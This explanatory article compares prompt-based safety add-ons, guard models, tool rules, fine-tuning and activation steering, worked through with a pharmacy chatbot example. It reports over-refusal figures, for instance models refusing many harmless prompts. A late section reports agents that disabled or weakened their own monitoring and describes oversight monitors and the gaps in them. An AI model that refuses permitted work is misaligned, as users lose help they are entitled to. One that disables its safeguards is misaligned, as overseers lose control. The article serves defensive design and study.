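# Add-on safety modules compared with fine-tuning and activation steering in language models

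## Where a safety measure can act on a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing and then on examples of helpful conversation, after which it can answer questions, summarise documents, write code and operate other software. It can also produce text that its operator does not want, such as instructions for a crime or unchecked medical advice. There are three broad ways to prevent this. An operator can put prompts, checks or rules around the model without changing the model itself; these are called add-on modules. A developer can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. An engineer can change the numbers that the model computes while it works on an answer, which is called activation steering.

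Advocates of the different approaches disagree about how much protection each measure gives, what it costs, how it affects the model's other abilities, and how far anyone can check or change it afterwards. Many of these disagreements arise from where a measure acts between the question and the answer, and who has access to that point.

### From text to answer

A small program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model swaps each token for a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Write $h_\ell$ for the list at one position in the text after layer $\ell$. Then, in the account that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives,

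$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the numbers for "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward term transforms whatever has collected at a single position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the running sum as a "residual stream" that every component reads from and writes to. After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the sum into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

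$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

Here LN is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is a table of numbers learned in training. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. A 300-token answer takes 300 rounds, and every token already written affects the next one.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the entries of $W_U$ and of the many similar tables inside the layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same for every user and every text until somebody trains the model again, so changing one affects every later conversation. The activations are the values, such as $h_\ell$, that the model computes for one particular text, so changing one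 affects only the run in which the change occurs.

A language model only maps tokens to probabilities, so a chat product needs an ordinary program around it. That program assembles the input by placing the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, before the user's message in a template that marks which is which. It can withhold a message from the model or an answer from the user. It also runs tools. For example, when the model writes a request to search a database, the program runs the search and adds the result to the text. The system logic is the part of this program that controls what reaches the model, what leaves it and which tools it may use.

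A system prompt and a line of system logic may express the same rule, but they work differently. The prompt reaches the model as tokens, just as the user's words do, and it has an effect only because training made the model likely to follow instructions in that position. A rule in the code doesn't depend on this training, so if the program never runs a certain tool, nothing the model writes can make it run.

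### Three places to intervene

Add-on modules act on a model's input or output. A system prompt changes the input. A guard model, a separate and usually trained model that labels text as allowed or not, can check the input, the output or both, and the surrounding program acts on the label. These modules need only a text interface and control of that program. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this level black-box access, meaning that a person can send inputs and study the outputs. They wrote about outside auditors, but their scale of access applies equally well to people who defend a model.

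Fine-tuning acts on the weights. The trainer gives the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and computes a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. Many small steps produce a new set of weights. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the examples are pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. All of these methods require access to the weights or a provider willing to do the training. A commercial fine-tuning service is a narrow version of what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which outsiders run processes on a model whose weights they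 cannot copy.

Activation steering acts between the layers. In its simplest form, an engineer collects two sets of texts, $P$ and $N$, say requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. The difference between the average activations on the two sets is the steering vector $v$, which the engineer then adds during later runs:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x), \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

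With these two sets, $v$ points roughly from answering towards refusing. The engineer has to choose the layer $\ell$ and the strength $\alpha$, usually by trial and error. Computing $v$ requires reading activations, and applying it requires writing to them in every run, so an interface that only displays activations is enough to compute $v$ but not to apply it. Such an interface is also enough for a probe, a small classifier that reads activations without changing them. According to the ACL conference tutorial *Inference-Time Steering for Safety* (2025), most steering methods for safety include a probe and add the vector only when the probe flags a request as unsafe, to avoid steering harmless ones.

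A safety measure can also act between the last layer and the visible text. Some methods adjust the next-token scores before the program picks a token. They do not change the weights or activations, but they need access to the scores, which a text-only interface does not provide.

Papers classify safety methods differently, which matters when comparing their results. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods into input, internal and output levels. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides defences into those that surround the model and those that alter it, and puts system prompts in the second group along with fine-tuning, although a system prompt changes no weights. The ACL tutorial lists system prompts under inference-time steering, along with steering vectors and "circuit breakers", a method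 that trains a LoRA adapter. It is safer to classify methods by whether they change the weights, the activations, or only the input and output text than to rely on these labels.

### "Training-free" and "plug-and-play"

Two common selling points in this literature are "training-free", which describes how a safety measure is made, and "plug-and-play", which describes how it attaches to a model. Writers often treat them as the same property. Si and colleagues use a strict definition of "training-free" that allows no gradient-based optimisation of the model or any helper component, which rules out LoRA adapters and trained guard models. A measure is plug-and-play if an operator can add it to an existing model and remove it again without changing the model, even if the component itself was trained.

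*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists plug-and-play use among the advantages of training-free methods. It also includes a small guard model trained to imitate a larger one, and methods that guide the main model with a separate reward model. The survey seems to use "training-free" to mean that the main model's weights are left unchanged, but these added components still required data and training before they could be plugged in.

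| Measure | Training-free? | Plug-and-play? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Yes | Text interface |
| Hand-written program rule | Yes | Yes | The surrounding program |
| Trained guard model | No | Yes | Text interface |
| Simple steering vector | Yes | Removable at once, but edits activations while in use | Read and write access to activations |
| LoRA adapter | No | Can be swapped in and out, but adds trained weights | Weights, or a provider's training service |
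| Full fine-tuning | No | No | Weights, or a provider's training service |

Some measures do not fit neatly into these categories. An operator can check a draft answer without new training by prompting an existing general-purpose model to do it. A steering vector with a probe in front of it is not strictly training-free if the probe was fitted by gradient descent. Some permanent changes to the weights also require no training. ProFS, a method described by Si and colleagues, uses linear algebra to find directions associated with toxic text and removes them from the weights.

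### Measures of protection

The usual measure of protection is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests that obtain a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are attempts to draw out a harmful behaviour $y$, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to one attempt, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. If twelve attempts in a hundred succeed, the rate is 12%, and lower is better. Their benchmark, HarmBench, supplies 510 behaviours that break laws or widely held norms, 400 of them in text alone and 110 with images. The categories include cybercrime, weapons, harassment, misinformation and copyright violation.

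The attack success rate depends heavily on $c$. Si and colleagues count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, even if it is rambling and useless. Stricter scorers require specific harmful detail. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected answers from 13 open models and ran the same answers through the scorers of five benchmarks. On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own scorer labelled 97% of the answers unsafe, while the strictest scorer labelled about 12% unsafe. Mazeika and colleagues found that with older scoring methods, the number of tokens a model may generate can also shift the rate by up to 30%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges averaged 57% accuracy at telling whether an attack had worked. Attack success rates are therefore most informative when compared within the same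 study, and rates from different papers may not be comparable at all.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use it. Over-refusal measures this problem as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The standard test, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe prompts that use similar words to unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts to catch models that comply with anything. The scoring separates full refusals from partial ones, in which the model declines and then answers anyway. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it, so a few sentences of instruction can change over-refusal substantially without changing the model's weights.

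### Measures of general ability

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which tests knowledge with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. Random guessing yields 25%, and the paper puts expert performance at about 89.8%, a figure that rests partly on an educated guess. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. By late 2024 OpenAI's o1 had reached 91.8%, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), and MMLU no longer separates the best models. This matters less for judging a safety measure, because the comparison is whether the same model scores lower with the measure than without it.

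GSM8K tests multi-step reasoning. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected 8,500 school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps each, and they score only the final answer. A mistake in one step usually makes that answer wrong, so a safety measure that disturbs a model's intermediate work should lower its score. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of the problems contained serious errors, but Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) cites a review that found 42% of them invalid. Here too, a change in one model's score is more informative than the score itself.

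MT-Bench tests open-ended conversation with 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay and coding. Another language model grades the answers, usually from 1 to 10. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that judge models can favour longer answers. When they padded answers with reworded repeats of the same list, two of three judge models preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 9%. A safety measure that adds warnings or shortens answers could therefore change an MT-Bench score without changing the quality of the answers.

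### A pharmacy's assistant

Suppose a pharmacy's website has an assistant that runs on a language model. Customers ask it about opening hours, repeat prescriptions, side effects, storage, and doses. One afternoon the pharmacy learns that the dosing guidance for one drug is under review. By the next morning, the assistant must stop giving dosing advice for that drug but still answer everything else, including questions about that drug's side effects and the doses of other drugs.

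The rule fits in one sentence, but it is hard to define which questions it covers. A customer may use a brand name or misspell it, ask how many tablets to give a child, or write "and how many of those?" three messages after naming the drug. Some customers will press for an answer after a refusal. Other questions look much the same but deserve an answer, such as whether to take the drug with food. The assistant can answer questions it should refuse or refuse questions it should answer, and the published benchmarks will measure neither failure. HarmBench collects behaviours that break laws or norms, and giving the dose of a licensed medicine does neither. XSTest checks for refusals of plainly safe questions, but it does not cover a rule that the pharmacy made this afternoon. The staff would have to write test questions of both kinds before morning. If the review ends next week with corrected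 guidance, the assistant will have to resume giving dosing advice for the drug, with the new figures.

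## The case for add-on prompts and rules

The pharmacy has until morning, and if it rents its model through a text interface, it can't retrain the model or access its activations. The staff can still change the text that goes into the model and control what happens to the text that comes out. The many published ways to do this range from adding one sentence to the prompt to having a second model inspect every message. They differ mainly in how much they depend on the main model following instructions.

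### Instructions and examples in the prompt

The simplest add-on module is a system prompt that contains the rule. Si and colleagues write the input to a chat model as a pair, $x_s$ for the system message and $x_u$ for the user's message. A prompting method applies some transformation $T$ to the pair and leaves the weights, $\theta$, as they were, so the answer $y$ comes from

$$y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid T(x_s, x_u))$$

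In Self-Reminder, a method from 2023, $T$ puts one safety instruction before the user's text and another after it. The second restates the rule just before the answer begins, in case the user's text is long or was written to draw the model away from its instructions. Wang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Driven Control for Trustworthy Code Agents*, cite a fall in the attack success rate from 67.21% to 19.34%. That is a large effect for a few lines of text, though almost one attack in five still worked.

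The pharmacy's system prompt would name the drug and its brand names, forbid dosing advice for it, and tell the assistant to refer those questions to a pharmacist. It should also tell the assistant to answer all other questions, because a prohibition alone can lead it to refuse questions about side effects. The program would then add a one-line reminder after each customer message. The model receives the earlier messages along with the newest one, so it can work out what "and how many of those?" refers to. The staff can only find out by testing whether it does so every time.

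Models also pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In-Context Defense, an early method of this kind, places several harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's question. Si and colleagues also describe Goal Prioritization, which uses a short policy statement and two demonstrations. One answers a harmless question, to show the model when not to refuse, and the other refuses a harmful question. The prompt also asks for a brief internal safety check before the final answer.

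Si and colleagues warn that small changes in wording, or an unbalanced set of examples, can make a model refuse too often or too rarely. The pharmacy should therefore choose two questions close to the boundary, one the model should refuse, such as how many tablets of the drug to take in a day, and one it should answer, such as whether to take it with food. Pairing a question about explosives with one about opening hours would teach the model very little about this rule.

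### Judging the request before answering it

A model may classify a request as unsafe when asked about it and still comply when the same request arrives as an ordinary message. SAGE, the method in *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025), tries to close this gap. Its prompt makes the model write a safety judgement $j$ first and the answer $y$ afterwards, in a single turn:

$$p_\theta(j, y \mid x) = p_\theta(j \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, j)$$

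The judgement then becomes part of the text the model uses to write its answer. If the assistant has just written that the customer wants a dose for the drug under review, a refusal is the more natural continuation. In one set of results, SAGE held the average attack success rate to 5% across seven kinds of attack, and the highest rate for any one kind was 18%.

Intention analysis separates the two steps further. In the first pass, the model receives the request $x$ with an instruction $x_{\text{analyse}}$ and writes down what the user is really after, which Si and colleagues call $z$. In the second pass, it answers with $z$ in view:

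$$z \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{analyse}}), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{analyse}}, z)$$

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) describes a defense that prompts the model in two passes. In the first, the model identifies the intention behind a request, with particular attention to safety, ethics and legality. In the second, it writes a response that conforms to the safety policy. The paper justifies this design by arguing that language models are already good at understanding text, and that finding the intention is a fairly simple case of that.

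In the pharmacy, $z$ might read: "The customer wants to know how many tablets of this drug to give a child." Because $z$ corrects for the misspelled brand name and the missing noun, the second pass has a clear case to decide. The program can also store $z$ with the answer, so the staff could see the next day which questions the assistant had misread.

The weakness of intention analysis is that a message that can mislead the model about how to answer can also mislead it about the user's intention, because the first pass uses the same text as an ordinary answer would. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) compared prompted intention analysis with a competing defence on two open models, Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Intention analysis did as well or slightly better overall, but did poorly against the more complex adversarial prompts. A customer trying to get round the rule might copy one of those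 from the internet, though an anxious parent asking about a child's dose is unlikely to write one.

### Checking a draft before release

A check can also come after the model has written something. In a method that Phute and colleagues published in 2023, the model drafts a reply $\tilde{y}$ and a verifier answers a yes-or-no question about whether the draft is harmful. The verifier can be the same model with a different prompt or a separate component. The program then acts on its label $c$:

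$$y = \begin{cases} \tilde{y} & \text{if } c = \text{safe} \\ \text{a refusal} & \text{if } c = \text{harmful} \end{cases}$$

Checking the draft answer can catch violations that no check on the request would, because some acceptable questions lead to bad answers. For example, a customer asks whether to take the drug with food, which the rule allows, and the assistant replies that two tablets after breakfast are best. A check on the draft could catch this if it tests whether the text states or implies a dose. If the verifier sees only the draft, the customer's phrasing can influence it only through what the model wrote.

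A refusal would discard the useful half of that answer. Break the Breakout, a related method, has the model criticise and rewrite its own draft until the draft meets the safety criteria or the program reaches a stopping point. The assistant could then keep the advice about food and delete the number of tablets. Pan and colleagues describe Aligner, a plug-and-play method that uses a separate model to correct the draft, though that model must first be trained on the differences between first drafts and better answers.

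All of these methods make the customer wait, because the program has to hold back the draft until the check is complete.

### Guard models on the input and output

A guard model is used only to check the main model's prompts and outputs. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) distinguishes input guardrails, which can reject a prompt before the main model receives it, from output guardrails, which stop unsafe text from reaching the user or unsafe commands from running. Many well-known guards, such as Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, are language models with up to several billion weights.

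Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built LEG, a small input guard with between 22 million and 304 million weights. A single text encoder, a network that reads text without generating any, feeds two classifiers. One labels the prompt as safe or unsafe, and the other marks the words that justify the label, so a reviewer can see why the guard blocked a message.

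Training the second classifier required word-level labels that existing datasets lack. Islam and Surdeanu obtained them by asking GPT-4o-mini two leading questions about each prompt, one that assumed it was safe and one that assumed it was unsafe. They kept the labels only when the model accepted the true assumption and contradicted the false one, and used only the words that both answers picked out. The reasoning is that a model that contradicts a false assumption in a leading question probably has a real basis for its answer.

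They also had to deal with words that are usually dangerous but sometimes harmless. During training, LEG puts extra weight on its mistakes about a word $t$ in proportion to how one-sided the word's use is:

$$\delta_t = \frac{|c_t^{\text{safe}} - c_t^{\text{unsafe}}|}{c_t^{\text{safe}} + c_t^{\text{unsafe}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $c_t^{\text{safe}}$ and $c_t^{\text{unsafe}}$ count the word's appearances in safe and unsafe contexts, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If "kill" appeared 90 times in unsafe contexts and 10 times in safe ones, $\delta_t$ would be about 0.8. When the correct label goes against the word's usual meaning, as in a question about killing a computer process, the method sets $\delta_t$ to zero so that the usual meaning doesn't count against the exception.

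The largest LEG model, trained on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, scored 87.5 out of 100 on that dataset's test prompts, 79.0 on a second dataset and 70.0 on a third. A guard with 8 billion weights scored 86.8 and 82.1 on the first two. So a small guard can match a large one on prompts similar to its training data, but its scores fall when the prompts differ.

That is a problem for the pharmacy. An off-the-shelf guard is trained to recognise hate speech and requests for weapons, but it isn't trained to flag the dose of a licensed medicine. Training a new guard would take a labelled set of questions that the pharmacy doesn't have tonight. A guard that reads a written policy would suit the pharmacy better, as would a general-purpose model with a checking prompt, which amounts to the draft check above. The ordinary guard is still worth running to catch the abuse that any public chatbot attracts.

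### Program rules on tool calls

Unlike the modules described so far, programmed rules on tool calls don't require a model to make a judgement. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, choosing tools and reading their results. An operator who builds agents with the Strands Agents toolkit can set rules on which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, without changing the agent's own code.

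Suppose the pharmacy's assistant looks up doses in a medicines database. The program could convert every brand name to its active ingredient and reject any dose look-up for the ingredient under review. Engineers can sometimes prove how such simple rules will behave. When the review ends, the staff delete the rule and the database supplies the new doses, so the model never has to learn them.

If the look-up fails, the model may still answer with an outdated figure, because its training data probably included the old dosing guidance. The tool rule therefore needs a draft check behind it. A rule about single calls can also miss information that someone pieces together from several. A customer who learns the maximum daily amount in milligrams from one look-up and the tablet strength from another can work out the maximum number of tablets. *RoboSafe*, a 2026 paper on robots controlled by models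 that process images and text, likewise describes fixed filters and prompts as poor at catching risks that depend on context or on the order of events. It proposes executable rules that take these into account.

A rule that runs before a tool call can also block an action before it happens, though this adds some delay. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of developer documentation, describes a service that monitors agents while they work and can stop some of them. The service does not hold up each step, so an action may be complete before the service flags it, and stopping the agent does not undo the action.

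### A complete module for coding agents

Wang and colleagues combined several of these parts into Reflex, a module for agents that write software. Reflex attaches to an existing agent without fine-tuning and inspects the agent's code before the agent commits to it.

The module begins with a cheap self-check. A short prompt shows a language model the code and its context and asks for one word, "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". Safe code skips the remaining steps, which keeps the average cost down. For unsafe code, the module searches two stores of reference material: a dynamic memory $M_D$ of repairs that worked earlier, and a static memory $M_S$ of coding standards and known vulnerabilities. With $q$ for the current code and context, it retrieves

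$$E = \begin{cases} \text{top } k \text{ from } M_D & \text{if } |E_{M_D}| \ge k_{\min} \text{ and } \max \text{sim}(E_{M_D}, q) \ge \tau \\ \text{top } k \text{ from } M_D \cup M_S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The module relies on past repairs alone if it finds at least $k_{\min}$ of them and the closest is similar enough to the present case, where $\tau$ sets the threshold. Otherwise it searches the general standards too. It then puts the retrieved material into a prompt that leads the model, over several turns, to identify the flaw and write a repair. Finally, the module filters the repaired code, tests whether it compiles, and adds successful repairs to the dynamic memory. Every step leaves a record that an auditor can read.

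Wang and colleagues tested the module on eight types of flaw from a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, with two or three coding scenarios for each. In each scenario, the agent completed unfinished C, C++ or Python code 25 times in each of five runs, and a static analysis tool checked the results for vulnerabilities. The agent wrote substantially more secure code with the module than without it. The code mostly still worked, and the module added little time and few tokens.

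This is good evidence about an agent's accidental mistakes, but weaker evidence about a person trying to get bad code past the module. The self-check is the obvious weak point, because unsafe code that passes it escapes repair and enters the dynamic memory as a safe example, where it could mislead later retrievals.

A similar module for the pharmacy would flag a possible dosing question, retrieve the new rule and earlier questions the assistant had handled correctly, and use them to draft an answer. It would soon be able to match "and how many of those?" to earlier dosing questions. But when the corrected guidance arrived, the memory would be full of refusals that no longer applied, and the staff would have to clear those as well as the rule.

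### The advocates' argument

Advocates first point out that the rules are in plain language. A pharmacist who has never trained a model can read the system prompt, notice a missing brand name, and add it. Si and colleagues also stress that prompts leave a record. An operator can number each version of a prompt, log which version produced which answer, compare two versions on live traffic, and go back to the old one if the new one causes trouble. If a customer later complains, the pharmacy can find out which rule applied at the time.

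However, the operator can read only the rule, not its effect. Two prompts that mean the same thing to a pharmacist may affect the model differently, and nobody can tell this from the wording. The claim that add-ons are transparent is strongest for program rules, whose effect follows from the code, and for stored judgements such as $z$, which at least show where a wrong answer began.

Prompts and output checks work even on models that a company offers only through an interface, and an operator who changes supplier can keep using them. Fine-tuning ties the safety work to one set of weights. An operator like the pharmacy may choose prompts and output checks for these reasons alone, without comparing attack success rates.

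The rules can also differ between customers who share a model. Islam and Surdeanu point out that whether a prompt is acceptable depends on law, culture and each organisation's policies. Pan and colleagues describe two systems that build on this idea. In CoSA, the model reads a safety configuration at run time, while OPO retrieves the relevant norms from a collection. A pharmacy chain could apply each country's guidance in its shops there without changing the underlying model.

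An add-on module leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an operator who removes it gets back exactly the original model. While the module is active, it may still affect answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning, according to Pan and colleagues, can overwrite knowledge that the model already had. They recommend training-free methods for operators who have little data or computing power, who must act quickly, or who want to change a model's tone or conduct without altering its factual knowledge.

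Some advocates hold that safety training mostly changes how a model presents what it already knows. Pan and colleagues cite URIAL, which used three examples and one system prompt to bring models without conversational training to about the level of fine-tuned ones. If that result held generally, a page of text could do much of what fine-tuning does. But they acknowledge that their methods work only on sufficiently capable models, which may have needed fine-tuning first, and that a method without training data may generalise badly to unfamiliar attacks.

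Their own small experiment, on Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat, supports add-on modules less than it first appears to. They conclude that training-free methods can match or beat fine-tuning, but the best overall result came from SCANS, a form of activation steering. It blocked 97.8% of adversarial requests and refused only 0.8% of harmless questions. URIAL, which uses only prompts, blocked 66.6%. RA-LLM, a checking method, blocked 98.0% but refused 36.1% of the harmless questions. SafeDecoding, the one fine-tuned method, blocked 94.6% but refused 54.4% of the harmless questions, which made it the worst for ordinary users. The experiment tested only one older model and one fine-tuned method, so it can't show which approach is better.

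In an August 2026 position paper (summarised in Daniel Vaughan's *Agent Safety as a Runtime Contract*, 2026), Ng, Han, Zhang and Wang draw on 52 incidents to make a separate argument about agents. They call safety training "structurally insufficient for autonomous agents" and want the program around the agent to block dangerous actions before they run and to accept a task as complete only on verifiable proof. On this view, training makes bad behaviour less likely, but an agent with access to real systems also needs limits that don't depend on its behaviour.

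### Long conversations, removal and write access

Models can follow instructions less reliably as a conversation grows, partly because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. Llama-2-13B, for example, has a limit of 4,096 tokens, and a long policy with demonstrations uses up some of them before the customer types anything. Pan and colleagues add that very long inputs can cause a model to drift from the intended meaning. Newer models accept far more text, but the problem remains. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs.

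When a model loses track of its instructions during a long run, the usual remedy is to repeat them. Self-Reminder already does this after every user message. An agent that works for hours without user messages would need its program to insert the reminder between steps. Repetition also uses tokens. OpenAI instead trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and it then stayed aligned for longer. This favors fine-tuning, since prompts work better when training has prepared the model to follow them.

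Program rules do not weaken in this way, and neither does a guard model that checks each message separately. But a guard that receives only the newest message can't determine what "those" refers to in "and how many of those?". Sending it the whole conversation means that it, too, must process a long text. The pharmacy could send the last few messages, which would cover most real exchanges, or have the guard check the draft answer, which is more likely to name the drug.

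Another objection is that anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the module. An operator can address this by hosting the model so that users can reach it only through the operator's program. The pharmacy's customers already use the model this way, so they can't delete the system prompt. Hosting doesn't solve the problem for a developer who has published a model's weights, because other people can run their own copies.

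Hosting also protects only the routes the host covers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* lists the company's Chat Completions interface as outside the monitoring system, although other safety checks still apply there. Smaller operators can leave a similar gap by accident. If the pharmacy later launches a phone app that calls the model directly, the app will have none of the website's rules unless somebody adds them.

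The problem is harder with agents, because an agent with permission to change files and settings may be able to change its own safeguards. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company said it was working to make its monitoring harder for models to disable.

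Developers can address this by keeping the module outside the agent's permissions. They can run the checks under a separate account that the agent can't write to, require a person to approve any change to them, and have the program block an action when a check gives no result. An agent that misunderstands its instructions can then ask for a weaker rule but can't put one in place. The pharmacy's customer assistant never needs permission to edit its own prompt. A coding agent that maintains the pharmacy's website might well have that permission by default, and the staff should remove it before they rely on the new rule.

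## The case for training safety into the weights

A safeguard outside the model works only while it stays in place. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model tends to refuse harmful requests even without an external rule against them. Most commercial chat models go through some training of this kind before operators write system prompts for them.

### From demonstrations to preferences

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer collects requests $x$ with good answers $y$ and adjusts the weights, $\theta$, to make each token of the answer more probable:

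$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The pharmacy could write questions about the drug under review, each with an answer that refers the customer to a pharmacist. But SFT contains no examples of what to avoid, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

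Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide it into three phases. SFT first produces a reasonable starting model. That model then writes two answers to each request, a person marks the better one, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, $r$. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the scores:

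$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the third phase, reinforcement learning changes the weights to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The KL term measures how far apart the two models are, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers that score well only because the reward model never learned to judge anything like them.

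RLHF is laborious, since it involves several models and has to generate new answers throughout training. DPO pursues the same objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the maximisation problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives

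$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The preference formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that depends only on the two models' probabilities. Write $d(y)$ for the log probability of an answer under the model in training minus its log probability under the starting model. The loss is then

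$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_w) - \beta\, d(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs in the training set.

### One preference pair from the pharmacy

Suppose $x$ is "How many tablets of this drug can I take in a day?" The preferred answer is "That guidance is under review, so please ask one of our pharmacists", and the rejected answer is "Take two tablets twice a day." The probability of any complete answer is tiny, so natural logarithms are easier to work with. The numbers here are invented.

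| Answer | Log probability before training | Log probability after some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral (preferred) | −30 | −26 | +4 |
| Dose (rejected) | −20 | −25 | −5 |

Let $\beta$ be 0.1. Before training, the two models are identical, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. After some training, the expression is $0.1 \times 4 - 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.9$. Since $\sigma(0.9) \approx 0.711$, the loss has fallen to about 0.341.

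As the model learns a pair, that pair has less effect on the next adjustment. This pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 at the start to $\sigma(-0.9) \approx 0.289$, so training concentrates on pairs the model has not yet learned. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

Although the loss has halved, the assistant is still more likely to give the dose than the referral. The dose was about 22,000 times as probable as the referral at the start ($e^{10}$) and is now about 2.7 times as probable ($e^{1}$). The two become equally likely only when the loss falls to about 0.313. The loss measures movement away from the starting model, so it would also fall if both answers became less likely and the probability of the dose answer fell faster. The staff would therefore have to test the trained assistant with real questions. They would also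 need many more pairs, including some in which the helpful answer is preferred, such as the question about taking the drug with food.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the usual form of RLHF at summarisation, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment, in models with up to 6 billion parameters. These results support DPO as a simpler way to train on preferences, but the experiments did not test resistance to adversarial requests.

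### Teaching the rules themselves

In preference training, the model has to infer a rule from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to also teach it the rule's text. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and trains it to be helpful without any safety data. It then puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt and has the model reason about a request and answer it. A reward model with access to the policy filters the results.

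OpenAI then removes the system prompt it used to produce the saved examples. SFT on what remains teaches the model to recall the policy and reason about it without having it in the prompt. Reinforcement learning then improves this reasoning, using scores from the same reward model. The method needs no human-written answers, so a developer can produce examples in bulk.

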